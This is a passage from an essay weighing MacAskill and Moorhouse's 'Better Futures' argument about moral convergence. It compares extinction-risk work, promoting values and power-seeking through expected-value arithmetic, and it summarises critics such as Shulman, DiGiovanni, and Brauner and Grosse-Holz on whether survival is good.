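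The essay also compares what Ruth could achieve *within* each scenario, so she still has to weigh the results by how likely the scenarios are. If the odds are 80 to 20 against convergence, survival work has to raise the chance of survival by four in 100,000, four times more than at even odds. At 99 to 1, the required increase is about one in 1,000. Someone who is almost certain that minds don't converge could therefore accept every figure in the essay and still seek power.

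MacAskill and Moorhouse say it seems possible for one person to raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000, but they don't show it. Tomasik guessed that a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to raise it by 0.1 per cent of its present level. If the present level is 80 per cent and the organisation has 80 staff, that is one in 100,000 each, so their figure is at the optimistic end of his guess. The figure for power-seeking is also optimistic, because it assumes that Ruth succeeds. If only one in ten people who try to become a hundred times more powerful succeeds, her expected gain is about 0.1 millionths.

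According to another footnote, the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. For example, a president with a thousandth of all power might be able to gain a tenth of it. Even without any multiplier, this would add nearly 10 per cent of the value the future would have if the president had all the power. If minds converge, eliminating the risk of extinction completely adds only 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1). To do as much good as by seizing power, the president would have to raise the value of the surviving future from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent. So the argument gives Ruth a reason for restraint, though she was never likely to become a dictator, while people who might become dictators would need some other reason, such as the benefits of cooperation.

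### Fragile futures and convergent ones

In August 2025, Carl Shulman made a similar argument in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. If the value of the future is the product of many factors, making the future ten times better may only raise its value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible. But in some worlds, people may systematically get things right because they are richer, reason better and bargain better, and success there would bring the best feasible future. Shulman therefore thinks we could gain a lot by protecting convergence where it would otherwise happen, for instance by preventing a permanent dictatorship that starts from very bad values.

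MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. Suppose every factor stands at 0.5 and Ruth can raise one of them to 1. With five factors, the value of the future rises from about 3 per cent of the best possible value to 6 per cent, which is a large gain. With a hundred factors, it rises from 8 × 10⁻³¹ to twice that, which is hardly worth the effort. She could also prepare for worlds where society has got every factor right except one, because fixing the last would raise the future from half of the best possible value to all of it.

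*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* draws a simpler lesson from the essay, which is that someone almost certain that people will converge on the correct values should work on survival, someone almost certain that they won't should try to make their own views prevail, and someone in between should help people to reflect. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it leaves out how much a person can achieve in each case. In the worked example with Ruth and Daniel, survival work overtook values work when the chance of convergence was only 6.5 per cent. The advice to promote reflection also assumes that reflection is how people find correct values. The post criticises MacAskill and Moorhouse for relying on this assumption without defending it.

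A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that, by the essays' own analysis, we will probably miss. The commenter suggested that we might instead try to make society steadily better, and wondered whether aiming at the target was a kind of fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs everything else. I think that would be a fair description if the chance of convergence were one in a billion. At 20 per cent, Ruth is taking an ordinary gamble, and preventing pandemics and dictatorships would also make society better.

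### Whether the stakes are the same size

The argument treats a millionth of the possible value as equally important in both scenarios. This is like treating 1 per cent of Ruth's savings as equal to 1 per cent of a billionaire's.

MacAskill raised a similar problem in his reply to Shulman. A mostly-great future could be easy to reach because people will converge on the right values, or because the correct values are bounded and many futures nearly satisfy them. He thinks the argument from stakes works in the first case. In the second, he says it "would be a big mistake" to assume that the gap between 0 and 100 per cent matters equally on every moral theory, because the percentages are just a convenient notation.

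This distinction may not protect his argument. If the two scenarios differ only in what people are like, the best feasible future is equally good in both, and Ruth can compare percentages. But moral realism makes broad convergence more likely, so the scenarios may also differ in what is valuable.

Suppose someone measures value in good human lives. If minds don't converge, her idealised values might be linear, and the best future might be worth 10³⁰ good lives. If minds do converge, they might converge on a bounded view that values no future above 10¹² good lives. A millionth of the possible value is then worth 10²⁴ lives without convergence and a million lives with it, so she should act on non-convergence even if it is very unlikely. If the numbers are reversed, the case for acting on convergence is overwhelming. Using good lives as a common unit is also disputable, since the two views may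 disagree about how much a good life is worth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a second reason for acting as if minds converge, which they call much more debatable. MacAskill thinks he would simply care more about what happened. He expects that broad convergence would leave him with strong preferences about the whole cosmos, in place of the common-sense values he expects to have otherwise. (The essay calls the latter preferences "scope-sensitive", but the contrast seems to require the opposite.)

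Someone with common-sense values was never very tempted to seek power, because they can be happy in a future that other people mostly shaped. But the argument doesn't apply to Bob, who wants utilitronium whatever anyone else wants. MacAskill would mind worlds without convergence less, but that doesn't make them matter less to Bob.

### Discounting worlds without convergence

Cotton-Barratt would also give much less weight to worlds where each person's idealised values differ. In those worlds even his own later self might want something quite different, so a world he helped to save probably wouldn't end up near his ideal, and he sees little reason to prefer one imperfect outcome to another.

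The reader who doubted that a person's later self would be such a stranger raised two more objections to this discount. First, people who don't converge may still get most of what they want through trade. Second, Cotton-Barratt's side might win whatever competitions decide the future and control most of it. That possibility makes a world without convergence *more* important to him, though it also revives the case for seeking power.

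Cotton-Barratt conceded that the outcomes he had pictured for this world should probably look quite different. He said he hadn't properly explored what would follow because in some sense he doesn't really believe in it. Disbelief is a reason to lower the probability of this world, which he put at 40 per cent. If he also discounts what happens there because he finds it hard to believe in, he counts the same doubt twice.

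### Betting on a fact of philosophy

The reader also objected that this isn't an ordinary risk. A coin could have landed the other way, but if minds converge because some moral arguments are better than others, they could hardly have failed to converge. In that case, Ruth is uncertain only because she hasn't worked out the answer.

This seems to make no difference in everyday cases. If Ruth doesn't know whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, she can accept the same bets on it as on a coin toss, even though the answer isn't a matter of chance. Similarly, she can assign a probability to a philosophical claim and use it to calculate expected value.

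The difference appears when many others face the same question. Imagine a thousand civilisations that never meet, each of which bets everything on a 10 per cent chance of success. If their chances are independent, about a hundred will succeed. If they are all betting on the same fact of philosophy, there is a 10 per cent chance that all succeed and a 90 per cent chance that none does. The expected number of successes is a hundred in both cases, so someone with linear values who cares only about the average will be indifferent between them. Someone who badly wants at least a few good civilisations to exist should be more reluctant to bet on the philosophical fact.

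Another difference is that thinking can settle a philosophical question but not a future coin toss. Ruth's 20 per cent may change a lot if she or someone else studies the arguments for another ten years. This is a reason to prefer choices she could later reverse over spending those years on a plan that works only if her present guess is right.

However, even if one moral view has the best arguments, convergence on it also depends on whether people can follow those arguments and whether their institutions let them speak. Daniel can influence some of these conditions, unlike a digit of pi.

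### If unconverged futures could be worse than extinction

The essay's calculation assumes that a future without convergence would be almost worthless by Ruth's standards, but never worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that people could easily create a future worse than nothing, for example by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe or punishing wrongdoers excessively. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep their argument focused. He doesn't think they are very unlikely or safe to ignore.

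Unconverged futures could change the result even if they were only slightly bad. If the best future is worth 1, a 20 per cent chance of a converged future worth 0.1 adds 0.02 to the expected value of survival. If unconverged futures were worth −0.025 on average, or one-fortieth as bad as the best future is good, the other 80 per cent of cases would subtract the same amount, and Daniel's work would have no expected value.

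Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that survival is probably good even if values drift. They compare what future people will want for the world with what we would want after reflection. These preferences could be *parallel* (both favour the same things), *orthogonal* (future people care about things we consider neutral) or *anti-parallel* (future people value exactly what we consider harmful). If people reflect well, their preferences should end up at least partly parallel to ours. If their values drift at random, they will probably become orthogonal, because there are vastly more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposites. Anti-parallel preferences should be rare, since hardly anyone will want to cause suffering on a galactic scale for its own sake.

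People can also do enormous harm without meaning to. Nobody invented factory farming to hurt animals, and future people might create huge numbers of conscious digital workers without considering how they feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, but think that even a little concern for such workers could do much to protect them. They also expect that some people will deliberately create minds in a state of bliss, and that this good could outweigh the accidental harm.

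Daniel probably can't rely much on later people stopping if settling space turned out to be a mistake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to stop adds little value, because people wise and coordinated enough to use it would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, while indifferent or malicious people would carry on. In a model where the value of the future most likely lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth only 0.07.

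Anthony DiGiovanni disputes their conclusion on two main grounds. The first is the moral view, which he defends, that some suffering is so intense that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for it. On this view, a future could contain a million times more happiness than suffering and still be worse than an empty universe. The fact that hardly anyone wants to cause suffering is then little comfort, because some would happen anyway.

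His second reason should also trouble people who give happiness and suffering equal weight. Many people think that a very good future needs a particular combination of things, such as knowledge, freedom, friendship and variety. Intense pain is terrible on its own. Good futures may therefore be much harder to produce than bad ones. This is awkward for MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue that the best futures are a narrow target. If terrible futures are a wide target, people who miss the narrow one could easily end up with a terrible future.

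DiGiovanni also questions a guess that future people will spend 40 times as many resources on things we would approve of as on the exact opposite. He would accept a ratio of 10 to 1 at most, because people who want to spread life will often spread suffering with it. If both kinds of spending are equally effective, then at 40 to 1 the good outweighs the bad for anyone who counts a unit of bad as less than 40 times as important as a unit of good, and at 10 to 1 that limit falls to 10 times. Neither ratio rests on much evidence, so a person's view of survival will depend heavily on how much they care about suffering.

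Even someone who expects humans to make space worse might want them to survive if the alternative is worse still. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that aliens, or another species that evolves on Earth, might settle space if we don't, and would probably share fewer of our values. DiGiovanni answers that these others would have to be much worse than us, because they might not settle the same space at all. If the chance that they do is one in four, their civilisation must be more than four times as bad as ours to make our survival the better option. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument is also strongest if humans would converge with each other but not with aliens. If no minds converged, or nearly all did, it would matter much less who settled space.

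DiGiovanni recommends work that people with many different moral views can support, such as preventing the worst kinds of suffering. He doesn't conclude that anyone should try to *increase* the risk of extinction. Trying to do so would betray people with other values, and a failed attempt could leave the survivors in a worse world.

Some of Daniel's work might qualify. Most pandemics that could threaten civilisation would leave survivors, and Forethought expects them to build a culture that is less trusting, less cooperative and less open-minded about morality. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing catastrophes from which humanity would recover does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. Someone who isn't sure that survival is good could therefore still support pandemic research. DiGiovanni cautions that anyone who mainly wants these other benefits should look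 for work that aims at them directly.

### MacAskill's changing estimate

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would have under 1 per cent of the best feasible value. He has since raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

A future with a low percentage could still be truly wonderful, because MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value with gambles. *No Easy Eutopia* points out that, if the target really is narrow, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many truly wonderful futures.

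The change makes a large difference to the value of survival work. The table assumes an 80 per cent chance of survival and gives each gain as a share of the best feasible value. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) sets out MacAskill's calculation for the last row, and the other two rows use the same method.

| Expected value if humanity survives | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making the surviving future perfect | Ratio |
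|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 79.2% | 396 to 1 |
| 5% | 1% | 76% | 76 to 1 |
| 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 to 1 |

Going from 1 to 10 per cent makes survival ten times as valuable but reduces the room for improvement by less than a tenth. Even in the last row, there is 36 times as much to gain from making the future better as from making survival certain. This doesn't show that Ruth's work is better than Daniel's, because nobody can make the future perfect. Brobin reports that MacAskill regards doubts about how much anyone can improve the future as the strongest argument against his view.

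The estimate also doesn't fit well with the figures in the argument from stakes, where the future was worth 10 per cent if minds converge broadly and almost nothing to Ruth if they don't. With a 20 per cent chance of convergence, the average is only 2 per cent. To bring the average up to 7.5 per cent, the middle of MacAskill's range, a future with broad convergence would have to be worth 37.5 per cent. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add nearly 4 millionths, which makes the case for acting on convergence stronger than it appears in the essay. But MacAskill may think that convergence is more likely than this, or that trade could make the future fairly good without it, in which case less depends on which scenario Ruth acts on.

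His range excludes the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which Will MacAskill calls "a big caveat". Suppose a future that avoids such suffering is worth, on average, 7.5 per cent as much as the best possible future. A 10 per cent chance of a future about two-thirds as bad as the best one is good would then bring the expected value down to zero.
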